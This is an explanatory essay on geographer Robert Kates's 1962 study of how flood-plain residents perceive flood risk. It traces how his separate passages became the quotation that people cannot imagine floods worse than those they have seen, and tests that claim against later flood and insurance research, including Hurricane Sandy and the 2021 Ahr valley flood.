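# Robert Kates's claim that people cannot imagine floods worse than those they have seen

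## What Kates studied on the flood plain, and what he found

In 1962 the American geographer Robert Kates reported that people who lived and did business beside rivers judged future floods by the ones they had recently experienced. Later writers turned his report into a stronger claim, that people cannot imagine floods worse than those they have seen. Writers on risk still quote it because it offers a reason why communities might prepare badly for a disaster larger than any they remember. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of artificial intelligence, used it in 2008 to suggest that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction. Kates himself was writing about how shopkeepers, landlords and householders in six American towns decided whether to stock sandbags or raise a floor.

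### Flood control after 1936

A flood plain is the low land that a river covers when it overflows. It is usually level, fertile and close to water and transport, and more than 2,000 North American cities stand on flood plains. Disasters such as the Johnstown flood of 1889 and the Mississippi flood of 1927 showed the danger of building there. Congress passed a first Flood Control Act in 1917, but the first nationwide programme came with the Act of 1936, under which the Army Corps of Engineers and other federal agencies built dams, dikes and levees.

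In *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management*, Kates (1962) began from the disappointing finding that average flood damage had not fallen after 25 years of heavy federal spending, and that estimates of the yearly total had risen. He gave three reasons: officials were collecting damage figures more thoroughly, floods had been somewhat more frequent in the short run, and people had kept investing in land that floods. The last reason troubled him most, because flood works reduced the damage to what already stood on the land but encouraged people to put more there. He expected the pattern to continue and wanted engineering combined with other measures. Still, he wrote near the end that floods and the money spent on controlling them were "dwarfed by the accepted realities of the nuclear age".

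Kates got the question from his teacher, Gilbert White, who had worked on water policy in Washington in the 1930s and had wondered what people would do with the land once the bulldozers had finished. In his 1942 dissertation at the University of Chicago, White argued that anyone managing a resource should consider every alternative and estimate its good and bad consequences. For floods, this meant considering much more than dams. Geographers in this tradition use "adjustment" for anything people do to reduce or bear flood losses, from sandbags and raised floors to insurance.

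White returned to Chicago in the mid-1950s, after ten years as president of Haverford College, and obtained a small grant to find out what had happened on the nation's flood plains since 1936. He distrusted the national damage statistics because the agencies that collected them had no common method, so his group went to look at how people were using the land. In the special studies that followed, Francis Murphy, who came from the Corps of Engineers, wrote on the regulation of flood plains, and Jack Sheaffer wrote on flood-proofing buildings. Kates studied how the people on the flood plain saw the hazard and their choices for dealing with it.

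According to Turner and Travis (2021) in *Robert W. Kates*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Kates dropped out of university after two years and worked for 12 years in a steel mill in Gary, Indiana. He took night classes because he hoped to become a schoolteacher, and the classes led him to White. He entered the Chicago doctoral programme in 1958 without an undergraduate degree and finished in 1962.

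Kates took much of his theory from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who had attacked the then-standard economic picture of choice, in which a person knows the options, weighs their probabilities and picks the best. Simon's theory of "bounded rationality" starts from the limits of the human mind. Slovic writes in *Perception of Risk from Asteroid Impact* that these limits force people to construct a simplified model of the world in order to deal with it. Simon's typical decision-maker is a "satisficer". According to Fordham's doctoral thesis on flood defence in England and Wales, geographers adopted the satisficer, who sets modest goals and tries to avoid major risks, as a more realistic substitute for the optimiser of economics.

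Slovic, Kunreuther and White (1974), in *Decision processes, rationality and adjustment to natural hazards*, noted that planners typically justified technical works by adding up benefits and costs, assuming that the people affected would behave in what the planners thought was an economically rational way. If those people were in fact relying on a simplified understanding of the river, the planners' estimates could be wrong. Kates therefore asked whether people chose consciously, from habit or hardly at all, what they knew when they chose, and by what standard they judged the result.

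### La Follette and five other towns

The main site was La Follette, Tennessee, a town about 40 miles north of Knoxville on the flood plain of Big Creek. The creek runs through the town and caused a major flood in 1950. Commercial and industrial building on the low ground had made the hazard worse.

Kates interviewed "managers", his term for anyone who decided how a flood-plain property was used. Residential managers were homeowners and landlords, and commercial managers were people with businesses on the flood plain. He used a 16-page questionnaire for both groups. He also walked the flood plain, recording which kinds of property a flood could damage and what marks earlier floods had left.

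The two groups had different reasons for being there. Residential managers told Kates that the outskirts of town were hilly and hard on older people, so they put up with the smell of the creek, the damp in their houses and the floods. The commercial managers tended to be the town's elite. Many of them wanted to move closer to the main highway south of town, mainly for trade rather than to escape the creek.

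Kates used five other places for comparison: Aurora in Indiana, Darlington in Wisconsin, Watkins Glen in New York, and Desert Hot Springs and El Cerrito in California. They gave him a range of flood frequencies. In flood records for 496 urban places in the United States, Desert Hot Springs was near the low end for flood frequency and Darlington was near the high end. La Follette was in the middle, like most American flood-plain towns.

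### Who expected another flood

Most of the people Kates questioned in La Follette saw the 1950 flood as one in a series and did not think it would be the last. Of his findings, this one fits the popular version of his claim least well. Some respondents, however, thought that the dredging of Big Creek had removed the danger. People also disagreed about what had caused the flood and about planning as a remedy. Half of the residential managers were sceptical of planning, compared with about 5 per cent of the commercial ones.

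A minority did not think in terms of repeated floods. Kates wrote of people for whom floods were "true acts of God", beyond human knowledge, and of others for whom floods "do not exist at all". He added that if such people had ever considered their own future on the flood plain, they had shrugged it off.

People's expectations of future floods were associated mainly with how they interpreted past ones. Managers who saw a pattern in earlier floods tended to expect more, while those who saw an isolated event, or a problem since cured, tended not to. Kates found no association between expecting a flood and level of education, which counts against the explanation that the unworried were simply ignorant. He also found none with length of time at the site, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of his claim. The interviews took place some eight years or more after the flood, so newcomers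 had missed it, and their expectations should have differed from those of longer-term occupants if only personal experience counted. One possible explanation is that, as Fordham notes, people on flood plains draw on the experiences of relatives and neighbours as well as their own memories.

Differences between towns were much clearer than these differences between persons. In Aurora and Darlington most managers were highly certain that floods would come again, while in Desert Hot Springs and Watkins Glen most thought it improbable. Kates concluded that the perceived frequency of flooding "is not a continuous function" (quoted by Turner and Travis). People's views fell into a few separate classes rather than shifting a little with each additional flood in the record, and the class partly determined what they did about the river. Neighbours largely agreed where floods were most or least frequent,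 and disagreed most where floods came often enough to remember but seldom enough to discount.

Nearly all of this concerns whether another flood would come. The slogan is about how large a flood people could imagine, which is a separate matter, since a shopkeeper in Aurora might be certain of a flood next year and still picture it at the height of the last one. William Travis, a former doctoral student of Kates who reports reading the whole dissertation, writes in *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates* that he finds in it "a sharp attenuation of ability to envision" events much larger than recent ones. Turner and Travis similarly describe a "greatly limited" ability. Both phrases describe a severe limit, but not the complete inability that "cannot" implies.

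### What people did about it

Kates sorted the possible adjustments into six kinds. A manager could bear the loss, take emergency measures such as sandbagging or evacuation, alter the building or raise the land, change the use of the land, control the water, or buy insurance. The six towns had used them very differently.

| Town | Expectation of future floods | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, Indiana | High certainty | Elaborate raising of structures, removal of goods and furnishings to higher levels, sump pumps, back-up valves |
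| Darlington, Wisconsin | High certainty | Raised structures, a local warning system, some work upstream |
| El Cerrito, California | Intermediate | Retaining walls, sandbags, sump pumps, yearly inspections |
| La Follette, Tennessee | Mixed, though most saw 1950 as one of a series | Emergency measures in mind among most commercial managers and few residential ones |
| Watkins Glen, New York | Low | Little or nothing |
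| Desert Hot Springs, California | Low | Little or nothing |

In general, people who expected to suffer losses tried to do something about them, and elaborate arrangements developed where floods had come repeatedly. Managers in Aurora had learned from experience to carry the furniture upstairs and fit valves to the drains, without needing anyone to explain flood statistics to them. If people are bound by their experience, those with a great deal of it may be fairly well prepared for floods of the usual size.

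In La Follette, where flooding was less certain, most commercial managers could name at least one emergency step they would take in a flood, but fewer than a quarter of residential managers could. Altering a building was often too expensive, especially for householders. Flood insurance was scarce in 1962, and the town's agents never offered it because they did not know the terms on which a client could get it. Kates also noticed that people with insurance were less likely to take other measures, and that bearing the loss looked more attractive where people could expect the community to help with relief.

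In towns like La Follette, people gave floods their full attention during a flood and for a short while afterwards, and then it faded. In a passage headed "Latent Opportunities and the Atrophy of Time", Kates reports that several business people there said they had laid in sandbags straight after the flood. In time they got rid of the sand and kept the bags, and when the interviewers came they were "uncertain as to the location of the bags". Travis thinks that sentence sums up the whole problem. These people had seen the flood and could presumably still imagine another like it, but they had stopped acting on the thought. This failure concerns floods of a size already seen, so it needs a different explanation from a failure to imagine bigger ones.

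### The engineers

Kates also examined the hydrologists' and engineers' estimates for La Follette, and found that these experts had trouble with uncertainty too. The engineers avoided it by publishing a number, and some residents by deciding that no flood would come.

The weak point was the estimation of very large floods, because the records are too short to give direct evidence of them. The 1,000-year flood has a one in a thousand chance of being reached or exceeded in any year. It should be smaller than the maximum probable flood, which engineers intend as something close to the worst the river could produce. Travis reports that Kates found a calculated 1,000-year flood for Big Creek that was roughly one and a half times as large as the maximum probable flood another source had calculated for the same creek. At least one of the estimates must have been badly wrong, and a reader who saw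 only one would have had no warning of it.

Kates attributed this to what the profession calls "engineering judgment", a phrase he thought could hide "a multitude of sins". The worst was that it obscured the probabilities needed to assess flood hazard. A guess, known as a degree of belief in probability theory, reached the public as fact. He understood why engineers would play safe and build too large, and asked only for a more exact account of how much of the result was due to caution.

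This part of the dissertation suggests that experts and laypeople differed less than later readers might infer from the slogan. The experts could imagine a flood larger than the one in 1950, since they had calculated several. But their method for estimating floods beyond their experience did not give a reliable answer, and it made the answer look more certain than it was.

### How much the interviews can show

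Slovic counts the work of White and his students, including this study, as perhaps the earliest research on how people perceive the risk of natural hazards. The study's main strength is its comparison of six towns with different rivers, which allowed Kates to show that people expected floods more, and prepared for them more, where floods were more frequent. A survey of La Follette alone would have left open whether its people were unusual.

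Kates's evidence came from interviews, most of them about one flood in one small town. Later accounts of the work give proportions and rankings but not the number of people they are based on, so a figure such as "fewer than a quarter" is only a rough indication. A survey also cannot separate the effect of frequent floods from the other differences between Aurora and Desert Hot Springs. The account of fading precautions depends on what people remembered years later. Kates inferred the limits of what people could imagine from what they told him and what they had done. He did not run an experiment in which only some managers learned about larger floods and then compare what the two groups expected.

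What people did about floods is an uncertain guide to what they could imagine, because money and power also shaped their actions. An elderly householder may leave a floor at its old height because she cannot afford to raise it, even if she can picture the water reaching it. Fordham places Kates, White and their colleague Ian Burton in one school of hazard research, and describes the criticism that such work relies too much on individual psychology and neglects social constraints. Turner and Travis record similar objections to the three men's 1978 book from social scientists who used economics and politics to explain who is exposed to hazards. Kates's own interviews give the critics some support, since older residents stayed by the creek because the hills were too steep, and nobody offered insurance. He almost never answered such criticism in public, but he and his colleagues later gave more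 weight in their models to people's capacity to adapt.

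## What the quotation says and how it was put together

The lines that later writers quote come from different parts of Kates's 157-page monograph and make different claims. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) quoted three passages, with page numbers, in *Facts vs. Fears*, a draft chapter on how people judge risk. On page 88 Kates described people who let the immediate past shape their flood forecasts, "seeing the future as a mirror of that past". On page 92 he wrote of the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". The best-known sentence, on page 140, is "Men on flood plains appear to be very much prisoners of their experience". On the same page he added that recent floods "appear to set an upward bound to the size of loss" that managers think they should worry about.

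Suppose a shopkeeper has once had three feet of water in her shop. Each passage predicts something different about her.

| Page | Claim | What it means for the shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | People cannot conceive of a flood that has never happened | She cannot picture six feet of water in the shop |
| 88 | People expect the future to repeat the recent past | She can picture six feet, but expects the next flood to reach about three |
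| 140 | People treat recent floods as the largest loss worth worrying about | She may think six feet possible, but prepares only for three |

A shopkeeper who has seen three feet of water can easily picture six. She can measure the wall to work out which shelves would go under, and may even agree that it will happen one day. If she still stores her stock at three and a half feet, her concern has an upper bound, meaning a largest loss that she thinks worth preparing for, but she can imagine a worse flood. If she could not imagine deeper water, she would neither expect it nor prepare for it. But she could also fail to prepare for a flood she can imagine, so the height of her shelves doesn't show the limits of her imagination.

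The popular paraphrase, that people cannot imagine floods worse than those they have seen, combines two passages. On page 92, Kates wrote about people's inability to imagine floods that have never occurred, which does not cover a flood that struck a town before a shopkeeper there was born. The emphasis on personal experience comes from page 140, where he discussed what people worry about. The paraphrase leaves out his claims about expectation and concern, which he could check more directly by asking managers what they expected and what they had done. It also leaves out the word "appear", which he used in both of the page 140 sentences.

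The word "inability" in the paraphrase is nevertheless Kates's own. The claim's plausibility depends on what he meant by "conceptualize". If he meant forming a mental picture, the claim is very strong, and the shopkeeper with her tape measure refutes it. If he meant treating an unprecedented flood as a real possibility when making plans, the claim is more plausible and is close to what he wrote on page 140.

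### Why the worst flood so far is a poor limit

Preparing only for the worst flood on record would make sense if the record were unlikely to fall. Over a long period it is quite likely to fall. Take the highest water level in each of the past *n* years and in each of the next *m* years. Assume that the yearly peaks are independent of one another, that conditions on the river do not change, and that no two peaks are exactly equal. The largest of all these peaks is then equally likely to come in any of the *n* + *m* years. Since *m* of those years lie in the future,

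chance of a flood worse than any in the past *n* years = *m* / (*n* + *m*).

A shopkeeper with 30 years of experience and 30 years ahead of her has a 30/60, or 50 per cent, chance of a flood worse than any she has seen. The result is the same for a small creek and the Mississippi, because it depends only on the order of the peaks, not their size. Kates wrote of *recently* experienced floods, and a short memory makes the mistake worse. If she remembers only the last ten years, the chance of a worse flood than she remembers in the next 30 rises to 30/40, or 75 per cent.

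Over a short period the mistake is small. After 30 years of experience, the chance of a new record next year is 1/31, or about 3 per cent. A shopkeeper who plans to retire next year can reasonably treat the worst flood she has seen as the worst she will face, but one who has just taken out a 30-year mortgage cannot.

The formula gives the chance of a worse flood but not how much worse it will be, which could be an inch or three feet. To judge the danger of six feet of water, the shopkeeper needs an estimate of how often the river rises that far. Suppose six feet is the level of the 100-year flood, which has a 1 per cent chance of being reached or exceeded in any one year. If the years are independent, the chance of escaping such a flood for 30 years is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74 per cent, and the chance of at least one is about 26 per cent. A shopkeeper can therefore easily spend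 a working life beside the river without meeting one, but her luck so far does not lower the 26 per cent chance for the next 30 years.

Some researchers hope that showing people the longer-term figure will persuade them to prepare. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) tested this in six high-stakes experiments in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*. They were concerned that people may ignore a stated probability once they have experience of their own. Kates expressed a similar worry on page 140, where he introduced the prisoners sentence by calling reliance on experience a major limit on people's ability to use better flood information.

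The assumptions behind the arithmetic often fail on real rivers. Dredging can lower the chance of a new record, new buildings and paving upstream can raise it, and wet years may come in runs. The people in La Follette who thought dredging had solved Big Creek's flooding believed that conditions had changed, which is not the error that the formula exposes. Whether they were right depended on how the dredging had affected the creek.

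### The availability heuristic

Kates wrote before the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the availability heuristic in 1973, which might explain the pattern he described. This heuristic is a mental short cut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and colleagues presented Kates's passages as illustrations of it, but this was their interpretation, made years after his interviews.

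They explained that the shortcut often works because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes an event memorable, such as a recent disaster or a frightening film. They compared the flood plain with the market for earthquake insurance, where sales jump after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade. Availability therefore plausibly explains why a recent flood dominates people's expectations and why their precautions lapse.

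Availability fits the claim of inability much less well. Slovic and colleagues counted events as available if they were easy to imagine or easy to recall, and they warned that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. Their example was research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists combine genetic material from different organisms. Leading scientists had publicly raised some remote risks of contamination, and they soon regretted it as speculation grew more frightening. The public had no trouble imagining a disaster that had never happened. If availability explains Kates's findings, a vivid account of a six-foot flood should be able to raise the shopkeeper's concern.

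People also draw on examples from outside their own lives. In studies of 41 causes of death, American college students and members of the League of Women Voters greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism, which few of them can have witnessed. Their estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths that two newspapers reported from each cause. Slovic and colleagues pointed out that newspapers may influence people's concerns and may also be influenced by them. Either way, the phrase "prisoners of their experience" fits these judgements only if experience includes what people read.

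Another experiment in the same chapter separates failing to think of something from being unable to conceive of it. The researchers showed students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each reason caused, with a final category for all other problems. Students who saw the full diagram put 8 per cent of failures under "other". A second group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Their figure for "other" should have risen to about 47 per cent to cover the missing causes, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average did almost as badly. Mechanics can conceive of a faulty ignition, so they must have given too little weight to causes the diagram left out. The shopkeeper may be doing the same with deep water, although an experiment about cars cannot establish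 that.

### How the passages became one quotation

Yudkowsky brought Kates's words into the discussion of human extinction, joining separate passages into one quotation. The quotation appears in both the August 2006 draft and the published version of *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It opens with the "inability" phrase from page 92, followed by an ellipsis, the sentence about prisoners from page 140, another ellipsis, and the upward bound. The first ellipsis skips 48 pages, and Yudkowsky gives no page numbers.

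Each part of the quotation matches the wording that Slovic and colleagues give, but Yudkowsky's order changes the emphasis. With the inability first, the sentences about experience and concern read as if people prepared only for familiar floods because they could conceive of no others. Slovic and colleagues started with the page 140 passage and quoted the page 92 phrase separately, as Kates's reason why flood control was so hard to improve. Yudkowsky also omitted the remark about the future as a mirror of the past, which is the clearest statement of the claim about expectations.

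Yudkowsky's references include both Kates's monograph and the 1982 published version of the chapter by Slovic and colleagues. He does not say which one he took the words from, and the wording fits either, since Slovic and colleagues were quoting Kates.

Yudkowsky's own summary moves a little further from page 140. He writes that experience of small hazards "sets a perceived upper bound on risks", whereas Kates wrote of a bound on the losses that managers thought they should worry about. Yudkowsky's phrase describes a belief about how bad things can get, and the shopkeeper who admits that six feet is possible does not hold that belief. His examples, however, are of people who guard against small floods and neglect large ones, which is the behaviour Kates described. He also softened the summary, changing "people" in the 2006 version to "most people" in the 2008 one.

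Yudkowsky published the essay *Availability* online in September 2007, and it is now on the website LessWrong. The book version wrongly attributes the same joined quotation to "Kunreuther et al.", with a footnote to Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*. That paper does not contain the quoted words or cite Kates. The 2006 draft and the 2008 chapter both credit Kates correctly.

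The footnote leads to a study in which Kunreuther and colleagues asked actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers what they would charge to cover various risks. One case was a leak from an underground storage tank, with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss. The actuarially fair premium, which equals the expected loss, would be $10,000. Underwriters asked for an average of about $17,500 when the probability and size of the loss were both well established, and about $32,300 when both were uncertain. These professionals charged more for poorly understood risks, and some preferred not to cover them at all. The study does not test Kates's claim, but its findings point almost the opposite way from the quotation the essay cites it for.

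Yudkowsky uses the quotation to explain why people refuse flood insurance even when a subsidy brings the price far below the actuarially fair level. Kates could not have been explaining those refusals, because Congress did not create the national flood insurance programme until 1968, and the agents in La Follette were not offering flood cover at all when he did his interviews. His idea may still help to explain later refusals, but the evidence has to come from people who had the chance to buy. Other explanations are possible, including that householders did not know the insurance was subsidised, a possibility one reader raised in a comment under *Availability*.

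### Normalcy bias and the Lucretius problem

Writers sometimes treat Kates's claim as an example of normalcy bias. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Normalcy bias*, defines this as refusing to plan for, or react to, a disaster that has never happened before, and illustrates it with Yudkowsky's sentences about people who guard against minor floods but not major ones. The definition fits a householder in Desert Hot Springs who has never seen a flood and does nothing about the possibility, but not a shopkeeper in Aurora who has fitted valves and raised her floor, though only to the height of the last flood. She plans for disaster and reacts to it, but underestimates how large it could be.

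A more closely related idea is the Lucretius problem, the belief that the largest thing a person has seen is the largest there can be. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare and extreme events, named it after the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote of people thinking this about rivers, among other things. The record-flood arithmetic is direct evidence against that belief. Yudkowsky's "perceived upper bound on risks" is closer to Taleb's idea than to Kates's page 140, because Yudkowsky and Taleb are both describing what people think is possible. A shopkeeper could accept the arithmetic, expect a worse flood within 30 years, and still leave her stock where it is because higher shelves cost too much.

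## Whether later flood research bears the claim out

Later research supports Kates fairly well in finding that people use past floods to judge what the next one will cost, and that many of their precautions lapse within a few years. His stronger claim, that people cannot imagine floods worse than those they have seen, has much less support, partly because researchers have mostly studied what people expect and buy rather than what they can imagine.

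### How likely and how costly

Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York City in October 2012, killing 43 people there and causing about $19 billion of damage. Six months later, Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan surveyed more than 1,000 homeowners on the city's flood plains by telephone for *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks* (2015). They asked how often a flood would reach the respondent's home and what the repairs would cost. They compared the answers with estimates from a computer model of 549 simulated storms, and counted an answer as correct if it fell within 50 per cent of the model's figure.

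| What homeowners estimated | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a flood | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Damage if a flood came | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Average yearly damage (chance × damage) | 35% | 18% | 48% |

Homeowners therefore overestimated the likelihood of a flood and underestimated the damage it would cause. Kates would have predicted the high estimates of likelihood from people who expect the future to mirror the recent past, since Hurricane Irene had also flooded the city in 2011 and about 70 per cent of the respondents had suffered damage from Sandy. The low estimates of damage fit his claim too, but many were only moderately low. When Botzen and colleagues widened the margin to 75 per cent, they counted 20 per cent of homeowners' estimates as too low and 17 per cent as too high.

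Past losses had a limited influence on these estimates. On the survey's figures, a homeowner whose last flood had cost twice as much as a neighbour's would expect about 20 per cent more damage next time, other things being equal. The estimates of homeowners who had never suffered flood damage followed the model more closely. This is some of the best evidence for Kates, because it suggests that living through one flood can make people worse at judging what another could do to their home. But it is only a correlation, and all the factors analysed together explained less than a fifth of the variation in expected damage.

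A homeowner's own repair bill may also have been the best evidence available, because the official flood maps gave a rough probability for each zone but no estimate of damage. The researchers asked about the cost of a flood, not of the worst possible flood, and they based the model's damage figure on the median water depth at each home. The survey therefore shows that many people underestimated the cost of a fairly typical flood, but it does not show how large a flood they could imagine.

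### Insurance after a flood

In the 1970s Howard Kunreuther led a survey of about 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,000 in earthquake-prone parts of California, published as *Disaster Insurance Protection* (1978). Many uninsured homeowners did not know that they could buy insurance, or on what terms, and people who knew someone with a policy were more likely to have one. Most homeowners expected no federal aid after a disaster, which counts against the theory that people go without insurance because they expect the government to pay.

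Insurance purchases are firmer evidence than survey answers. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched 18 years of American flood insurance records with 643 large floods that led to presidential disaster declarations. In flooded communities, policies per person rose by about 9 per cent at their peak, then declined steadily. After nine years he could no longer detect an effect. The pattern resembles the story of the sandbags in La Follette, and it recurred when the same community flooded again.

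Price cannot explain the rise and fall in insurance take-up, because the federal programme charged nearly the same before and after a flood. Price may help explain why so many people never buy insurance. The programme set most premiums 30 to 40 per cent above expected damage to cover its running costs, so homeowners who declined were not necessarily misjudging the flood risk. Federal rules may account for part of the rise, since people who accept some kinds of disaster aid must keep flood insurance afterwards.

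Two of Gallagher's other results fit the popular version of Kates's claim poorly. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, purchases rose about a third as much as in the flooded communities, so people evidently responded to floods they had only seen on the news. Purchases also rose by the same amount after costly floods as after less costly ones, so homeowners did not seem to be using a new flood to learn how much damage to expect.

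The decline need not mean that anyone forgot. Gallagher could not tell which policies ended because a house had changed owners, but purchases fell back faster where the population was growing. He also showed that a model in which newcomers know only about floods since they arrived could reproduce the decline. If that is the explanation, a town may become less prepared even though the residents who lived through a flood still remember it.

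More recent evidence suggests that some people do learn lasting lessons from a flood. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, examined insurance purchases after Sandy inside and just outside the official 100-year flood zone. Purchases rose in both areas, but the increase vanished after three years inside the zone and was highly persistent outside it, where buying was entirely voluntary. This is probably because people inside the zone already had an official warning, while people outside it had just discovered that the water could reach them. Fading memory alone would not explain the difference between the two areas.

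### When the next flood is much larger

Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022), in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, compared 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts. The two events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. The researchers scored how the second event differed from the first in severity, the people and property exposed, their vulnerability and the harm done. Vulnerability had fallen in 80 per cent of the pairs, so communities usually learn something from a disaster.

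In seven pairs, the second event was much more severe than the first, on a scale that local people had probably never experienced. Six of these second events did more harm than the first, and none did less. In Malmö, Sweden, a storm expected about once in 24 years caused €6 million of damage. A few years later, in 2014, a rainstorm expected about once in 135 years overwhelmed the sewers and caused about €66 million of damage.

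Kreibich and colleagues offer two explanations. Levees, reservoirs and sewers work only up to a design limit, and authorities usually act after a disaster rather than before one. The researchers attribute the delay partly to a bias that leads people to give too much weight to events they have experienced. But they did not measure what anyone had expected, so they inferred the role of bias. A much larger flood will usually do more damage even where people foresaw it, and a town may reasonably decide not to pay for sewers that can handle a once-in-135-year storm.

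### The Ahr valley in July 2021

The Ahr, a tributary of the Rhine in western Germany, is a better test because researchers have reconstructed both its older floods and the official estimates of the danger. Roggenkamp (2023), in *Das Ahr-Hochwasser im Juli 2021*, reports that residents saw the flood of June 2016, the largest the river's gauges had measured, as the flood of the century, and the state environment agency classified it as one too. People by the river accepted flooded cellars in return for an attractive location.

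On 14 and 15 July 2021 the river rose far higher and killed 134 people in the valley. Heiko Lemke, who lived downstream in Sinzig, said that nobody there had expected such a height, despite the flood of 2016. When firefighters came to evacuate people at two in the morning, "we thought that wasn't possible", he told Claims Journal (2021). His words sound like Kates's claim that people cannot imagine a worse flood. But such remarks, made after the event, do not show whether people had never thought of a larger flood or had thought of one and dismissed it.

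The valley had flooded on that scale before. Roggenkamp had worked out the flow of earlier floods from high-water marks and the shape of the valley.

| Flood | Peak flow near Altenahr and Dernau (cubic metres per second) | Deaths in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| July 1804 | about 1,200 | 63 |
| June 1910 | 450–650 | 52 |
| June 2016 | 236 | 0 |
| July 2021 | 1,030–1,230 | 134 |

A house in Dernau bears marks for the floods of 1804 and 1910, and Roggenkamp and a colleague had described the river's historical floods in the district's yearbook in 2014. The 1804 flood had occurred, but nobody alive had seen it, so the valley's case fits the popular paraphrase of Kates better than his own phrase about "floods that have never occurred".

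Officials left the older floods out of their calculations. Rhein and Kreibich (2025) explain in *Causes of the exceptionally high number of fatalities in the Ahr valley* that the hazard maps relied on flow records that began in 1947. They examined the public prosecutor's files on all 134 deaths and found that 75 per cent of the fatal accidents they could locate happened outside the zone mapped for an extreme flood.

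According to *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser* (Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues, 2022), the authorities calculated that "extreme" flood by multiplying the flow of the 100-year flood by only 1.26. Before 2021 they put the 100-year flood at 241 cubic metres per second, which would make the extreme flood about 304, or roughly a quarter of the flow in 1804. German rules did not expressly require mapmakers to include historical floods. Including them takes a lot of work because the old flood marks are scattered and uncertain, and engineers have since altered many rivers.

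Using only the 74 years of gauge records, Vorogushyn and colleagues calculated that a flood like that of 2021 should occur less than once in 100 million years. When they added five historical floods, their central estimate was about once in 8,600 years, with a range from 2,600 to more than 58,700. They caution that even that interval may be too long, because the largest floods may arise from different processes than ordinary ones. The river had reached a similar flow only 217 years earlier. *Fluvial deposits of the Ahr River reveal recurring high-magnitude flood events*, a sediment study led by Christoph Zielhofer of Leipzig University, adds evidence of another great flood in about the sixth century.

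Officials thus relied on the gauge record much as Kates's shopkeepers relied on personal experience. Like the engineers in La Follette, the officials had calculated a flood larger than any the gauges had measured, but they set it only a little higher. Preparing for a repeat of the 1804 flood would have helped a great deal, but it would not have been enough. Rhein and Kreibich give an estimated peak at Altenahr of 7.29 metres in 1804 and about 10.2 metres in 2021, for a similar flow. The water rose higher in 2021 because buildings had taken up much of the valley floor and debris had blocked the bridges.

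The warnings did little to help residents expect a larger flood. A forecast issued the day before predicted a peak of 5.74 metres at Altenahr, and one newspaper in the wider region advised readers to move belongings in their cellars to higher shelves. Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021*, surveyed 1,315 people online in the two worst-hit states. In Rhineland-Palatinate, the Ahr's state, 29 per cent had received no warning. Across both states, 85 per cent of those who received one had not expected very severe flooding. People who had been through more floods said they had known better how to protect themselves.

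### Building behind the levee

Yudkowsky draws another argument from *The Environment as Hazard*, the 1978 book by Burton, Kates and White. He reports that dams and levees make floods rarer but apparently create a false sense of security, so people take fewer precautions. He says each flood then does so much more damage that average yearly damage rises. This is a form of the levee effect, in which people build behind a defence that keeps out smaller floods, and a flood that overtops it does more damage than before.

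Whether the average yearly damage rises depends on how much people build. Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and a flood does $100,000 of damage to each house.

Before the levee, with 10 houses: 10 × $100,000 × 0.10 = $100,000 a year.

After the levee, with 150 houses: 150 × $100,000 × 0.01 = $150,000 a year.

Average damage has gone up by half, but it would have gone down with fewer than 100 houses. Yudkowsky states the rise without this condition, and it does not hold in general. After the Danube flood of 2002, Germany and Austria spent about €3.6 billion on defences, warnings and other measures. Kreibich and colleagues report that the river's peak flow was about 30 per cent higher in 2013, yet damage fell from €4 billion to €2.32 billion. Two floods cannot establish a long-run average, but they show that a larger flood can do less damage on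 a defended river.

A rise in flood damage after a dam is built does not prove that the dam caused it, since towns also grow for other reasons. In the 1920s the regional government planned flood defences for the Ahr, but according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Flooding in the Ahr Valley*, work on the nearby Nürburgring race track delayed them and they were never built. People filled the valley floor with houses anyway. Engineers had straightened the river and reinforced its banks, but it lacked the large defences that are supposed to draw people onto flood plains.

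People can also choose to build behind a levee without a false sense of security. Suppose a riverside site is worth $2,000 a year more to a family than a site on the hill. If the expected flood loss by the river is $10,000 a year, the family is better off on the hill, but a levee that cuts the loss to $1,000 makes the riverside site worthwhile. Average damage can therefore rise as more families move to the river, even if every family judges the risk correctly. This calculation leaves out deaths and the cost of the levee, and it assumes that families bear their own losses. If they expect disaster relief to cover most of the damage, they may build even where the total loss exceeds the benefit, without misjudging the flood risk.

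The evidence that defences create false security is mixed. In New York, homeowners who completely trusted the city's flood management expected roughly a quarter less damage than others did, which fits the idea. But Botzen and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of about 1,000 Dutch households, in which people near poorly protected rivers thought floods less likely and less damaging. If dikes made people feel safe, people near these rivers should have thought floods more likely and more damaging.

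### Poverty and politics

The geographers Michael Watts and Ben Wisner were among the critics who thought that poverty and politics, more than perception, keep people in danger. A family that can afford land only beside the river may fully understand the danger and still have to live there. Better information will not enable the family to move, and they will have the least money to rebuild after a flood. Kates left this criticism largely unanswered.

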